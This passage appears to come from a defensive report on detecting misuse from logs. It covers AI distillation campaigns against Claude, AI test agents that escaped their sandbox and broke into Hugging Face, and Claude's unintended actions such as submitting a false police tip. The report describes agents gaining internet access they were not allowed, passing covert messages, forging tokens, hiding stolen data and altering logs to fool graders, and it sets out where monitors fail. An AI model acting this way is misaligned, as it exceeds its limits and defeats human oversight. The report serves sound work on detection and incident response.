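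Suppose instead that the service first groups accounts by payment card and finds 400 cards that each pay for ten or more accounts. It then has only 79,800 pairs of groups to compare. At the same rate of chance matches, it would find about eight false links along with the 45 real ones between the attacker's ten groups. An analyst could check all of them in a day.

This example is an easy case for the service. If the attacker had used a separate card for every account, the service would have nothing to join in step 3 and would have to start from something else, such as a repeated prompt. The service must also ignore the minutes of its own outages, because an outage stops everyone's requests at once.

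### Offices, universities and resellers

A company with 60 employees can show almost every sign of a coordinated attack. The employees share a network address and a company card, start work at nine, and may all use a prompt that the IT department wrote. A provider that has verified the company can exempt it from being flagged, but may then miss an attacker using a key stolen from the company.

A class of 200 university students may pay separately, but they will send variations of one homework question from the campus network on the evening before the homework is due. An analyst could wait to see whether the traffic stops after the deadline. Exempting universities would be risky, because Anthropic found that people setting up fraudulent accounts most often exploited its programmes for education, security research and startups. In response, it tightened the checks on accounts in those programmes.

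A reseller controls all of its accounts, but its customers write the prompts, so correctly linking the accounts can still lead to the wrong conclusion about who wrote the prompts. Anthropic describes a proxy network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation traffic with unrelated customers' requests. The February report doesn't specify whether its total of 16 million exchanges excludes such requests.

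False links can also build on one another. If account A shares a card with account B, and B shares an address with account C, the method above puts all three in one group even if A and C have nothing in common. A student with a part-time job could connect a university to an employer this way. Requiring two separate kinds of evidence for each link would prevent many of these mistakes, but would also miss attackers who share only one detail.

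### The campaigns of spring and summer 2026

Anthropic's September 2026 threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, describes campaigns by seven Chinese companies. The largest, by operators affiliated with Alibaba, involved over 151 million exchanges between May and July, about nine times the February total for all three companies.

Alibaba added the same instruction to every request, telling Claude to write out its reasoning between text tags before answering. According to Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026), this let Anthropic trace the activity of more than 3,500 accounts to one effort. The instruction was a particularly useful clue because the operators had hidden many of the usual ones. For example, one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts used home internet connections, disposable email addresses and virtual payment cards.

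The number of requests per account varied enormously between campaigns:

| Campaign | Exchanges | Accounts | Period | Average per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Over 3 million | 273 | 10 days | About 1,100 |
| Alibaba, at its peak | Nearly 3 million | Over 3,500 | 1 day | About 850 |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | Over 1,500 | 20 days | About 13 |
| Moonshot, forwarded customer requests | Almost 300,000 | 5,380 | 10 days | About 6 |

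These averages are rough because Anthropic doesn't say how many accounts were active each day or whether all of Zhipu's exchanges went through the 273 accounts. But no sensible limit would flag an account for sending six requests a day.

Moonshot's requests were also hard to recognise from their content. According to Anthropic, Moonshot secretly forwarded some of its customers' questions to Claude, passed off Claude's answers as coming from its Kimi model, and saved at least some of the exchanges for training. The questions therefore came from people doing real work, which is the hard case for query monitoring described earlier.

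Anthropic doesn't say how it learned what Kimi's users saw, and its own logs would not normally include that information. One way to get it would be to send Kimi a unique phrase and search Claude's logs for it, much as Dragos did with its planted secrets.

Other campaigns left more specific traces. Claude gives customers a "thinking signature", a reference to its private reasoning, instead of the reasoning itself. Moonshot and DeepSeek saved these signatures, opened new sessions and got Claude to turn them back into text. Signatures that appear in sessions that didn't produce them would be worth searching for, although a developer who copies part of an old conversation into a new one might cause a false alarm. Another company first sent over 12,000 test requests, each with a different technique for extracting Claude's reasoning. Claude rejected most of them, and the company used the successful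 techniques in a larger attack. A provider that logs rejected attempts could notice such testing before the larger attack starts.

Attackers sometimes revealed what they were doing in their own requests. SenseTime, for example, used Claude to write its distillation software and to start and monitor training runs. Records of those requests are stronger evidence of training than even a large number of suspicious questions. But SenseTime also bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors. Anthropic's logs list those conversations under the original users and contain no record of the sale.

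When Anthropic banned Alibaba's first pool of accounts, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool. A shift like this can help an investigator link accounts, because accounts that suddenly take over the same work probably belong to the same operation. But some accounts in these pools also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so it would have been wrong to attribute all of the pools' traffic to Alibaba.

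In June, Anthropic told US senators in a letter that Alibaba had used 25,000 fake accounts for nearly 29 million exchanges between April and June (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*). The September figure, which covers May to July, is five times as high. The September report doesn't reconcile the two counts. Either the traffic grew very quickly after the letter or Anthropic later traced more of the earlier traffic to Alibaba.

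### Reading summaries instead of conversations

Staff at a large provider cannot read millions of conversations to find campaigns like these. In 2024 Tamkin, McCain and colleagues at Anthropic described an early solution in *Clio*. Their system works in four steps:

1. A language model writes a short description of each conversation, such as "asks for help debugging a website".
2. Software converts the descriptions into lists of numbers and groups similar ones into clusters.
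3. A language model gives each cluster a title and a summary that leaves out personal details.
4. The system arranges the clusters under broader headings, so that staff can start with a general topic and move to narrower ones.

If a service grouped 10 million conversations a day into clusters averaging 2,000 each, staff would have 5,000 summaries to read. At 20 seconds each, that would take about 28 hours, or a day's work for three to four people. Clio helped Anthropic find a network of automated accounts that was producing spam for search engines, although none of the conversations looked like a violation when read alone.

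This method is best at finding activity that is both common and distinctive. If 100 malicious conversations ended up in a cluster with 1,900 harmless ones, the summary would probably describe the harmless ones. To protect privacy, Clio also hides clusters with too few users, which could conceal an attack that came from a single account.

Later systems depend less on people browsing topics. In 2025 Anthropic described a monitor for sessions in which Claude operates a computer. A model summarises each session and then summarises groups of those summaries, to reveal harm that is visible only in aggregate. The monitor by Brown and colleagues, described earlier, uses clusters to help decide which requests to block.

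Even a good summary of the conversations can miss a fraud whose victims think they are talking to a person. Anthropic's September report describes a Chinese app studio that used Claude to run more than 4,700 fake people on its dating apps. Over two weeks in April, they talked to at least 25,000 users and sent about 2.36 million messages. The instructions to Claude looked like those of an ordinary companion app, and no single exchange showed that the studio advertised its service as fully human. Clustering would probably group these conversations with ones from honest apps, under a title like "romantic role-play".

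Other records exposed the studio more clearly. Most of its accounts were affiliated with proxy networks, and Anthropic says its general checks for account abuse often catch such accounts. The studio also used Claude to build the apps, and its developer documentation described a component that activated only while an app store was reviewing the app. An investigator who linked the coding requests to the chat messages would have been much more likely to recognise the fraud.

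Another case from the same report involved a military researcher. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese military researchers and tech giants caught using Claude* reports that account metadata, together with content that Anthropic's safeguards had caught, linked this user to Chinese research institutions, including the army's Academy of Military Sciences. The researcher had used Claude to write roughly 16 software modules for electronic warfare and attacks on air defences.

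### What several providers could see together

OpenAI and Google have also reported distillation, though the published accounts include less detail about their logs. According to Just Security, OpenAI told a US House committee in February 2026 that DeepSeek employees had developed ways around its access restrictions and systematically collected its models' outputs. Lawfare reports that Google described an attack of 100,000 queries to Gemini. That is fewer queries than Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek, but the providers may define an attack differently, so the counts are hard to compare.

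A campaign can use several providers at once, so each sees only part of it. According to Anthropic, Zhipu sent hacking challenges to another US company's best model and had Claude grade the answers. Anthropic's logs would contain the grading requests, and the other company's would contain the attack.

The NSA, CISA and FBI advisory *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (September 2026) recommends comparing activity across model providers, cloud platforms and the services that forward requests between them. This would be difficult when forwarding services strip out user information. The agencies also advise providers to watch for new accounts that immediately reach their maximum usage, subscriptions with unusually heavy use for their price, and traffic on the scale of a large company. A startup that has just launched a popular product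 could show all three signs.

### Replies from China and doubts elsewhere

The accused companies have said little in public. Moonshot and MiniMax had issued no formal response to the February accusations, according to iTiger's *Anthropic Accuses Three Chinese AI Firms of "Illegal Distillation"*. In June, Alibaba had not answered a request for comment from the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, according to Chen and Zhang's *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (2026). Broadband Breakfast's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026) reported that DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai did not immediately respond to the Associated Press about the US advisory.

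In response, China's Ministry of Commerce called the claims groundless and said distillation is a common practice that US companies also use, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). Anthropic agrees that distillation is a legitimate technique but objects to fake accounts and unauthorised copying, which the ministry's argument about common practice doesn't address.

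Independent critics have mostly questioned how much the copying helped rather than whether it happened. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argued that 150,000 exchanges would have a negligible effect on DeepSeek's next model. He estimated that Moonshot and MiniMax had together collected 150 to 400 billion tokens, enough to improve a model meaningfully, but he didn't consider this crucial to their abilities. In *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, Beren (2026) also considered the effect oversold. Both wrote before Anthropic reported the 151 million exchanges. Anthropic replies that in its own research, fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected produced large gains. Its logs can show how much text a company received, but measuring the benefit would require training the same model with and without that text.

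The clearest disagreement is over Moonshot's Kimi K3. In July a White House official, Michael Kratsios, said that Moonshot had built it by distilling Claude Fable 5. SiliconANGLE's *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI of copying Anthropic’s leading frontier* (2026) quotes the researcher Braden Hancock, who objected that Fable had been public only since 1 July, about two weeks before K3 came out. He thought this left no time to collect the data and train a model. The September advisory repeated the accusation. Anthropic's account of Moonshot's campaign, published two days later, says that most of the forwarded requests went to its Opus models and doesn't mention Fable. Anthropic's published findings therefore don't support the strongest public claim about Moonshot, though the government may have had evidence from elsewhere.

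The advisory also contains a mistake that readers can check without logs. It lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but Anthropic did not release that model until September 2025. Global Times' *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* complained that the agencies had provided no evidence. The newspaper has an obvious interest in saying so, but a wrong date in such a serious accusation makes the missing records more important.

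Anthropic has interests of its own. It uses the findings in its February report to argue for limits on chip exports to China, which would hold back some of its competitors. *Anthropic’s Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO* (Osmonbekov, 2026) connects the dispute with Alibaba to Anthropic's planned share listing, since investors will want to know whether competitors can copy its models. These interests do not mean that Anthropic invented the campaigns. The technical details are specific, and falsely accusing a company as large as Alibaba would be a considerable risk. But Anthropic's interests give it more reason to publish its most striking cases than the accounts it banned by mistake.

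Anthropic gives no figure for legitimate users banned by mistake. It says its systems can ask suspicious users to verify their identity, and that it bans accounts that fail to do so. In a count of banned accounts, a legitimate user who ignores the request or doesn't want to hand over a passport would look the same as a fraudster who can't provide one. Readers also can't calculate recall from these reports, because they don't include campaigns that Anthropic missed.

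A lawsuit could force Anthropic to show its evidence to the companies it accuses. A Chinese specialist in intellectual property compliance told Caixin Global that US technology companies had chosen to lobby rather than sue because neither US nor Chinese law clearly defines distillation (*AI distillation in China leaves US tech giants at odds*, 2026).

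## Two 2026 incidents reconstructed from logs

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for public use. OpenAI had not intended the agents to attack anyone outside the test. Each company published a timeline of the intrusion based on its own records, whereas Anthropic's distillation reports give only one company's account of the logs.

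### How a test turned into an intrusion

The test was ExploitGym, a set of tasks that measures how well a model finds and exploits software flaws. The agents worked in sandboxes, isolated environments meant to keep them off the internet, but they could reach Artifactory, an internal service that supplied software packages. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents exploited flaws in Artifactory to get online and inferred that Hugging Face might hold the solutions to their tasks. They then used leaked credentials and flaws in Hugging Face's dataset processing to enter its production systems. An unreleased research model did most of this, and GPT-5.6 Sol did the rest. OpenAI had turned off some of its usual safeguards to measure what the models could do.

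The agents also used Artifactory to leave messages for one another, although OpenAI had meant them to work separately. In late May, more than six weeks before the intrusion, an OpenAI team noticed some of this activity, along with forbidden internet access.

### What Hugging Face recorded and when it noticed

Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) came out on 27 July. It covers about 17,600 actions by the agents, which the investigators grouped into about 6,280 clusters. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* summarises the timeline and gives the number of actions for each day:

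| Day in July | Actions recovered | Main activity |
|---|---|---|
| Thursday 9 | 3,779 | Leaving OpenAI's sandbox; setting up a way to send commands |
| Friday 10 | 1,135 | Reconnaissance |
| Saturday 11 | 7,677 | Entering Hugging Face's production systems and gaining administrator rights |
| Sunday 12 | 3,892 | Searching internal systems with stolen credentials |
| Monday 13 | 1,130 | Copying data out; trying to keep access; cleaning up |

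Over a quarter of these actions came before the agents entered Hugging Face's production systems, so the company needed another source for them. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that the agents had taken over an outside sandbox and used it as their base. While stopping the intrusion, staff retrieved some of the agents' logs from that sandbox, and they later matched these with records from their own platform. Most victims will never get a copy of the attacker's logs. Even in this case, the agents may have taken other actions that left no recoverable record.

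Most of the 17,600 actions failed, according to Fortune (2026). Failures can help with detection, because a burst of refused requests from one machine is unusual. But they slow down an investigation, because investigators have to separate them from the actions that worked.

Hugging Face's first public account, *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026), credited AI with discovering the break-in. It said that the company uses a language model to sort through security signals, and that correlating those signals revealed the break-in. But according to noze, the later timeline shows that several security tools, including the SIEM, had produced signals, and nobody correlated them or raised their priority while the attack was under way.

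Both accounts can be true if the correlation came late. The agents first got data out of a production machine at 04:38 UTC on Saturday, according to OpenAI's timeline. The last action Hugging Face recovered was at 14:14 UTC on Monday, nearly 58 hours later. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day, which suggests the weekend contributed to the delay.

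Combining three signals from Saturday evening might have revealed the attack early. At 19:53 UTC the agents created a container with unusually high privileges. At 21:23 they enrolled a compromised machine in the company's private network, and at 22:43 they used a stolen credential with administrator rights over several groups of machines. An engineer might have a good reason to do any one of these. A rule that required all three within three hours, on linked machines or accounts, would probably raise few false alarms, and it would have alerted someone about 39 hours before the last action of the attack. However, such a rule is easy to write after the attack, and another intruder might do only two of the three.

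The agents also sent commands and stolen data through public services, including Hugging Face's own public datasets, so a filter that blocks disreputable addresses would not have stopped them. They compressed the data and scrambled it with a key, so a simple search of the logs found only 25% of the stolen secrets. The investigators found the rest after reproducing the key. A company that relied on the simple search would have left the other stolen credentials working.

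Outsiders can check a small part of the attack without relying on either company's logs. SC Media's *Dead drops in public*, a security vendor's sponsored article, describes two public repositories where the agents stored tools, command output and stolen files. The vendor's monitoring catalogued 544 objects there and retrieved 510. These objects cover less than nine hours of the roughly 108-hour campaign.

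### Language models as forensic tools

At one minute per action, an analyst would need nearly 37 eight-hour days to read all 17,600 actions. Hugging Face used language models for much of this work, having them reconstruct the timeline, list the credentials that the agents had touched and separate real damage from decoy activity. The company says this took hours instead of days.

Hugging Face first tried models from commercial providers (Claude Opus and Fable, according to noze), but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests. An investigator has to submit real attack commands and malicious code, and the safeguards couldn't distinguish this from preparing an attack. Hugging Face therefore ran GLM-5.2, a model whose weights anyone can download, on its own machines. This also meant it didn't have to send the stolen credentials in the logs to an outside provider.

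SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* advises responders not to assume that their tools will work on real attack material. A company can test its chosen model beforehand on the records of an old incident, so that it has time to find another if the model refuses.

An analyst can tell that a model has decoded a scrambled message correctly when the result is a working command. A model's judgment about which activity was a decoy is much harder to check, and in the experiments on agent traces described earlier, models often gave answers their evidence didn't support. According to the noze summary, no outside forensic team had confirmed Hugging Face's reconstruction.

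### Three alerts at OpenAI

OpenAI's monitoring raised alerts before and after the intrusion. Its report describes what responders did each time:

| Alert | What responders found | What they decided | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 June: a scan for open network ports | ExploitGym agents were using Artifactory as a message board and as a route through the network | They did not need to stop the evaluation | Agents kept the administrator access they had gained the day before |
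| 5 July: an Artifactory outage after heavy agent activity | An unauthorised user, plugins that could run commands, and changed settings | Take Artifactory offline, revoke credentials, rebuild it and block the known flaws | Evaluations resumed on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet early on 8 July |
| 19 July: unusual identity requests linked to Artifactory | Agents had gained administrator rights in OpenAI's research infrastructure | Stop ExploitGym and rebuild the affected systems | Responders found the link to Hugging Face on 20 July |

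On 27 June the detection tool worked, and the responders correctly traced the alert to the evaluation. This also gave them an innocent explanation for the port scan, since agents in a hacking test are supposed to scan for weaknesses. But scanning was only acceptable against the test's own targets, and the agents were scanning the surrounding network.

On 5 July responders treated the problem as a serious compromise of one service. They preserved its storage and reported the flaw to its developer, JFrog. But the leaders of the incident response didn't realise how significant the messages between agents were. The repairs closed the routes responders knew about, and the agents soon found others.

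The third alert came six days after the Hugging Face intrusion ended, when agents in other test runs attacked OpenAI's own infrastructure. OpenAI's report lists no alert for the days when its agents were inside Hugging Face, so without this later attack the company might have taken much longer to learn that it was responsible for the intrusion.

Investigating the alert also took time. It came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, and responders began stopping the test runs at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, the agents read 956 secrets, including credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool, and took full control of a machine.

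### One credential for many agents

OpenAI had given many of its agents the same Artifactory credential. The shared credential was convenient for downloading packages but made it much harder to tell from the access records which agent had done what.

Suppose 300 agents all sign in as "package-reader", and one of them leaves a message. The access record might read "02:14:09, package-reader, wrote notes.txt", which shows only that one of the 300 agents wrote the file. If the record includes a network address, an investigator can look up which agent's container had that address at 02:14, provided that somebody kept a list of address assignments. The time matters because containers often last only minutes, and a later one may reuse the address. Without the list, the investigator has to search 300 agent traces for the file name. If each agent had its own credential, the access record would identify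 the agent, and responders could cut it off without stopping the other 299.

OpenAI removed the shared credential from new work after the July outage. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that the agents then built a new message board in a part of Artifactory that required no sign-in. Access records for those messages might therefore not include an account.

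Agents stole signing keys from both companies and used them to forge identity tokens that the systems accepted as genuine. The record of a request made with a forged token can list a real service account that had nothing to do with the request. An investigator could look for forged tokens by checking the access records for any token that the identity service has no record of issuing. This requires the service to log every token it issues and give each one a unique identifier.

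### How the two investigations met

When Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, it didn't know which model the agents used. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether OpenAI's data were affected.

On 20 July OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials in files from an outside storage account that the agents had used, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two because its intruder had stolen them. It had also found the same storage account and the hostname of OpenAI's Artifactory service in its own investigation.

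Each match could have had another explanation:

| What appeared in both investigations | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|
| Two Hugging Face credentials | Two unrelated attackers had obtained the same credentials |
| OpenAI's Artifactory hostname | OpenAI was a Hugging Face customer, so some of its machines had reason to connect |
| The outside storage account | Its credentials had leaked publicly, so several people could have used it |

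Coincidence is very unlikely to explain all three. But neither company could have made the comparison from its own logs alone, and they made it only because OpenAI wanted some credentials cancelled. If Hugging Face had published the name of the storage account on 16 July, OpenAI could have searched for it four days earlier than it did. Companies hesitate to publish such details partly because doing so can warn an attacker to move.

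The two timelines still differ in places. In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Dubach dates the first recovered command with full control of the outside sandbox to 04:01 UTC on 9 July. According to OpenAI's timeline, agents first ran code in what appears to be the same sandbox at 08:30 and first gained full control at 11:34. The earlier time is plausible because OpenAI also records agents sharing instructions for breaking into the sandbox at 03:32. Hugging Face had logs from the sandbox itself, so it may have had better evidence for those hours.

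### OpenAI's new monitoring and what it might have caught

OpenAI is extending the same basic monitoring of identities, networks and configuration changes to all its research environments. It is adding sensors on individual machines and planting bait to expose intruders. It is also building a tool to stop every evaluation of a given type at once.

The largest change is to *chain-of-thought monitoring*, in which software examines a model's actions and the reasoning it writes as it works. OpenAI already did this, mainly for models its staff used for coding. It is now extending the monitoring to training and evaluations, and aims to cover all work in which a model has tools. The system should notify staff within 30 minutes of concerning activity and page someone at any hour for the most severe cases.

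OpenAI says that if this system had been running at the time, it would have paged the company's security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI made this claim after studying the incident closely, and it acknowledges that hindsight improved its ability to find this kind of behaviour. The report also gives no false positive rate, so readers can't tell how many false pages staff would have to check.

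A page would have helped only if someone acted on it. On 27 June staff received an alert, investigated and let the evaluation continue. OpenAI's new procedure addresses this more directly than the monitoring does, because staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false. Under that rule, the June responders should probably have stopped the evaluation, because they had confirmed that the activity was real.

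Agents may also try to hide evidence from a monitor. OpenAI found that its models sometimes tried to erase or alter their outputs and message logs to hide their cheating from automated graders. None of the attempts OpenAI observed changed the logs its graders and monitors used, and the models wrote openly about these attempts in their reasoning.

### Anthropic searches its own records

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July led Anthropic to look for similar behaviour by Claude. On 23 July, Anthropic began reviewing transcripts, its name for agent traces. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains how the search grew from an initial set of about 141,000 transcripts of security tests in which Claude might have had internet access. An AI agent searched that set, and Anthropic identified three cases in which Claude had broken into real organisations' systems.

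This search missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Anthropic found them in August while collecting material for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. They contained a fourth break-in, from January. In all four cases, Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet. A search based on which tests were supposed to be online could therefore miss the relevant transcripts.

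Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. It first selected those with signs of internet access, such as web addresses, which left 9.2 million, or about 2%. Claude then reviewed these. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

Finding the four known incidents again is a useful but small test of the method. The first stage closed about 472 million transcripts without further review. Even if a random sample of 10,000 of them contained no incidents, by the 3/*n* calculation described earlier, up to about 140,000 of the closed transcripts could still contain one.

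In October Anthropic published results from a different part of its records. ITmedia's *「警察に虚偽情報を送信」 Claudeが“軽微な違反”をやりたい放題* reports that the review had expanded to tests that deliberately used live websites, internal use of Claude, and training environments with internet access. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups the findings into four categories: running commands on a server through a software flaw, submitting sensitive forms, bypassing data restrictions, and using link-shortening services to evade a limit on Claude's web tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic says the known cases had minimal real-world impact.

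Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* describes individual cases. For several of them, a log of web traffic alone would probably have looked ordinary:

| What Claude did | What the traffic log would probably contain | What the agent trace adds |
|---|---|---|
| Submitted a real government form when the practice copy was unavailable | A normal form submission | Claude's task involved a practice copy |
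| Submitted forms several times, expecting another confirmation page | Normal form submissions | The instructions were to stop before the final step |
| Used a public dashboard's access token to get data that normally cost money | Requests with a valid token | Claude was working around the fee |
| Used shortened links to get around a length limit | A request for a short address | The long address behind it |

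These requests are permitted in much the same way as a distillation attacker's questions. The agency that received the form could not know about the instruction to stop, because only Anthropic had a record of it.

### Why a false police tip took more than two months to surface

The best-known case began on 18 July, when Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page had a form for submitting information about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia. Claude wrote on the form that it had seen someone matching the description near the scene, although the page described no suspect. It left the name and contact fields blank and submitted the form.

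Anthropic found the submission on 28 September, 72 days later. It told the police on 7 October, according to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*. ITmedia reports that Anthropic told them on 8 October, after finishing its technical checks. By the police's dates, the delay was 81 days, including nine after Anthropic found the submission. The police called the delay "unacceptable".

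Claude's instructions help explain why nobody noticed sooner. They prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but they did not prohibit submitting forms. A monitor that checked each action against those instructions might have found no violation. Internet access was also part of the task, so a search for unexpected connections would not have selected this transcript.

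The order of the review added to the delay. Anthropic started with security tests that were supposed to be offline, which was sensible because a break-in does more harm than a false form. It reached tests on live websites later, so the tip was among the last records it searched.

Nobody complained either. The police website marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to investigators. Anderson (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* that the police learned of the tip only when Anthropic told them, and then found it in the website's records. The spam filter spared detectives a false lead, but it also removed the most likely way for someone outside Anthropic to discover the problem. Even if a detective had read the tip, the blank contact fields would have given no hint that an AI model had written it.

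Anthropic has since suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that blocks an action, ends the task and alerts a person when a model aggressively probes its test environment, tries to escape it or unexpectedly gets online. The police tip involved none of these behaviours. Engadget's *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites* reports that Anthropic has also built tools to detect and block the kinds of behaviour described in its October report. To catch another false tip, such a tool would have to assess what Claude writes in a form, because the user may have asked Claude to submit the form.

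## Insiders and misused permissions in access records

Theft by a company's own staff is similarly hard to detect. An engineer who steals a model's files may need to open those files every day for their job, so each access record would contain a valid account and an allowed request. To find anything wrong, an analyst has to compare the engineer's activity with what is normal for that person and that job.

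### Calculating a behaviour baseline

A simple behaviour baseline takes five steps:

1. Choose the principal, such as one engineer's account.
2. Choose an action and a period, such as model files opened per day, and count.
3. Compare the new count with the principal's own past. Subtract the average, then divide by the standard deviation, which measures how much the count usually varies.
4. Make the same comparison with peers, such as engineers on the same team.
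5. Alert an analyst if the scores pass a threshold, such as 3.

Suppose an engineer normally opens four model files a day, with a standard deviation of two, and then opens 60. The score is

(60 − 4) / 2 = 28

That is far above the threshold. But the engineer may have been on call when a model failed, and opened dozens of versions to find the faulty one. The same 60 files get very different scores depending on the comparison, as these invented figures show:

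| Compared with | Average | Standard deviation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The engineer's ordinary days | 4 | 2 | 28 |
| Teammates on the same day | 5 | 3 | 18.3 |
| The engineer's last 90 days, ten of them on call | 10.2 | 17.7 | 2.8 |
| Other engineers' on-call days | 55 | 10 | 0.5 |

Adding on-call days to the baseline prevents the false alarm, but it can also hide a theft. Ten on-call days with 60 files each raise the standard deviation from 2 to nearly 18, so the engineer could copy 60 files on a quiet day and still score below 3. It would be better to use the on-call rota to keep separate baselines for on-call days and quiet days. A thief could still wait for an on-call shift, so an analyst might also check whether the files belonged to the model that failed.

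An engineer can also steal slowly. Taking three extra files a day would raise the daily count from four to seven, a score of only 1.5, but would add up to 60 extra files in 20 working days. If the daily counts are independent, the 20-day total has a standard deviation of about 9, so with the extra files it would score nearly 7. Real work is less regular, because a new project can raise someone's count for weeks.

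The method works poorly for shared service accounts. If several teams' programs sign in through one account that opens an average of 4,000 files a day, with a standard deviation of 300, another 60 files add only 0.2 to the score. The account may also have no peers to compare it with. Even if an analyst noticed the extra files, the access record would not identify the person responsible, which was also the problem with OpenAI's shared Artifactory credential.

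### Comparing events instead of counts

In *Dynamically Modelling Heterogeneous Higher-Order Interactions for Malicious Behavior Detection in Event Logs*, Larroche, Mazel and Clémençon (2021) argue that counting events per user discards too much information. An account that signs in to many new machines may look suspicious, but people often have good reasons to do so, so an analyst would want to know whether similar users normally use those machines.

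The Decades model scores each event by how likely its combination of users, machines and programs is. For a remote sign-in, a model of this kind estimates how likely the user is to connect from a particular machine and how likely that user is to go from there to the destination, then multiplies the two. With invented numbers, an engineer signing in to the model store from their own laptop might score 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. The same engineer reaching the payroll server from a test machine might score 0.01 × 0.001 = 0.00001, and an analyst should probably look at that sign-in.

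Decades represents each user and machine as a list of numbers learned from past events. Users with similar habits should get similar lists, so an engineer's first use of a machine need not look unusual if the rest of the team already uses it. Regular retraining lets the model follow changes in the network.

Larroche and colleagues assume that malicious events are rare and that they differ from harmless ones in some way. The second assumption is doubtful for insiders. If an engineer opens the usual files from the usual laptop and later sells their contents, the access records may look normal.

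### Accuracy on simulated and real records

Companies that catch a malicious insider seldom publish their logs, so it is hard to measure how well these methods work on real insiders. Researchers mostly test them on simulated employees or on a red team's activity in a real network. Larroche and colleagues tested Decades on a real dataset with labelled red-team activity and report that it detected that activity effectively. But a red team usually imitates an outsider who has taken over an account, and its members have no ordinary work at the company that could disguise what they do.

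Methods can perform much better on simulated logs than on real ones. Canale's methods, described earlier, did so partly because the real log had a single source.

Another reason is that the people who build a simulation invent both the normal employees and the thieves. If they leave out on-call shifts, job changes and employees covering for a sick colleague, the simulation lacks the cases most likely to cause false alarms. A simulation with a realistic base rate also contains very few thieves. If a detector finds four out of five, its recall is 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 28% to over 99%.

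### Linwei Ding's uploads from Google

Court papers describe one insider in unusual detail. Linwei Ding joined Google in 2019 as a software engineer and worked on the software that runs its AI data centres, so he had permission to read confidential documents about them. In January 2026 a jury convicted him of stealing trade secrets about Google's chips and the systems that connect them.

The dates and records below come from the U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), which contains prosecutors' allegations. The verdict established that Ding stole trade secrets but did not confirm every detail.

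| Date | Alleged event | Record |
|---|---|---|
| 21 May 2022 to 2 May 2023 | Ding uploads over 1,000 confidential files to a personal cloud account | Network activity history |
| 2 December 2023 | Ding, in China, uploads more files to a second personal account | Network activity, which Google detected within six days |
| 4, 6 and 8 December 2023 | A colleague scans Ding's badge at his US office | Entrance video |
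| 8 December 2023 | Ding tells an investigator that he wanted evidence of his own work, and signs a statement that he has deleted all copies | Signed statement |
| About 29 December 2023 | Google learns that Ding presented himself to investors as a Chinese startup's chief executive, then searches his history and finds the first series of uploads | Network activity history |

The first uploads went unnoticed for about 19 months, although Google had a record of them. Google detected the later upload in December and questioned Ding, but apparently did not search his older activity for another three weeks. An alert about one upload is a good reason to check everything else the account has sent out. If Google had kept its records for only 90 days, as CloudTrail's event history does, the search would have found none of the first uploads.

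A daily count might not have caught Ding. A thousand files over 346 days averages about three a day, much like the slow theft in the example above, though he may have uploaded them in bursts. According to prosecutors, he also copied text from Google's documents into Apple Notes on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded those, which helped him avoid immediate detection. A rule that looked for the hashes of confidential documents would have missed the PDFs because they were new files.

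Travel and badge records could have helped if Google had combined them. Google had an alert, the "Impossible Location Signal", for employees whose badge and network address appeared in different places. Prosecutors said Ding asked his colleague to scan the badge so he would appear to be at work in the US. The scans hid his absence from anyone checking attendance, but if he signed in from a Chinese address on the same day, they also created the mismatch this alert was meant to detect. The indictment does not mention whether it went off. Ding had also been in China from October 2022 to March 2023, during the first series of uploads, but a trip abroad is not suspicious by itself.

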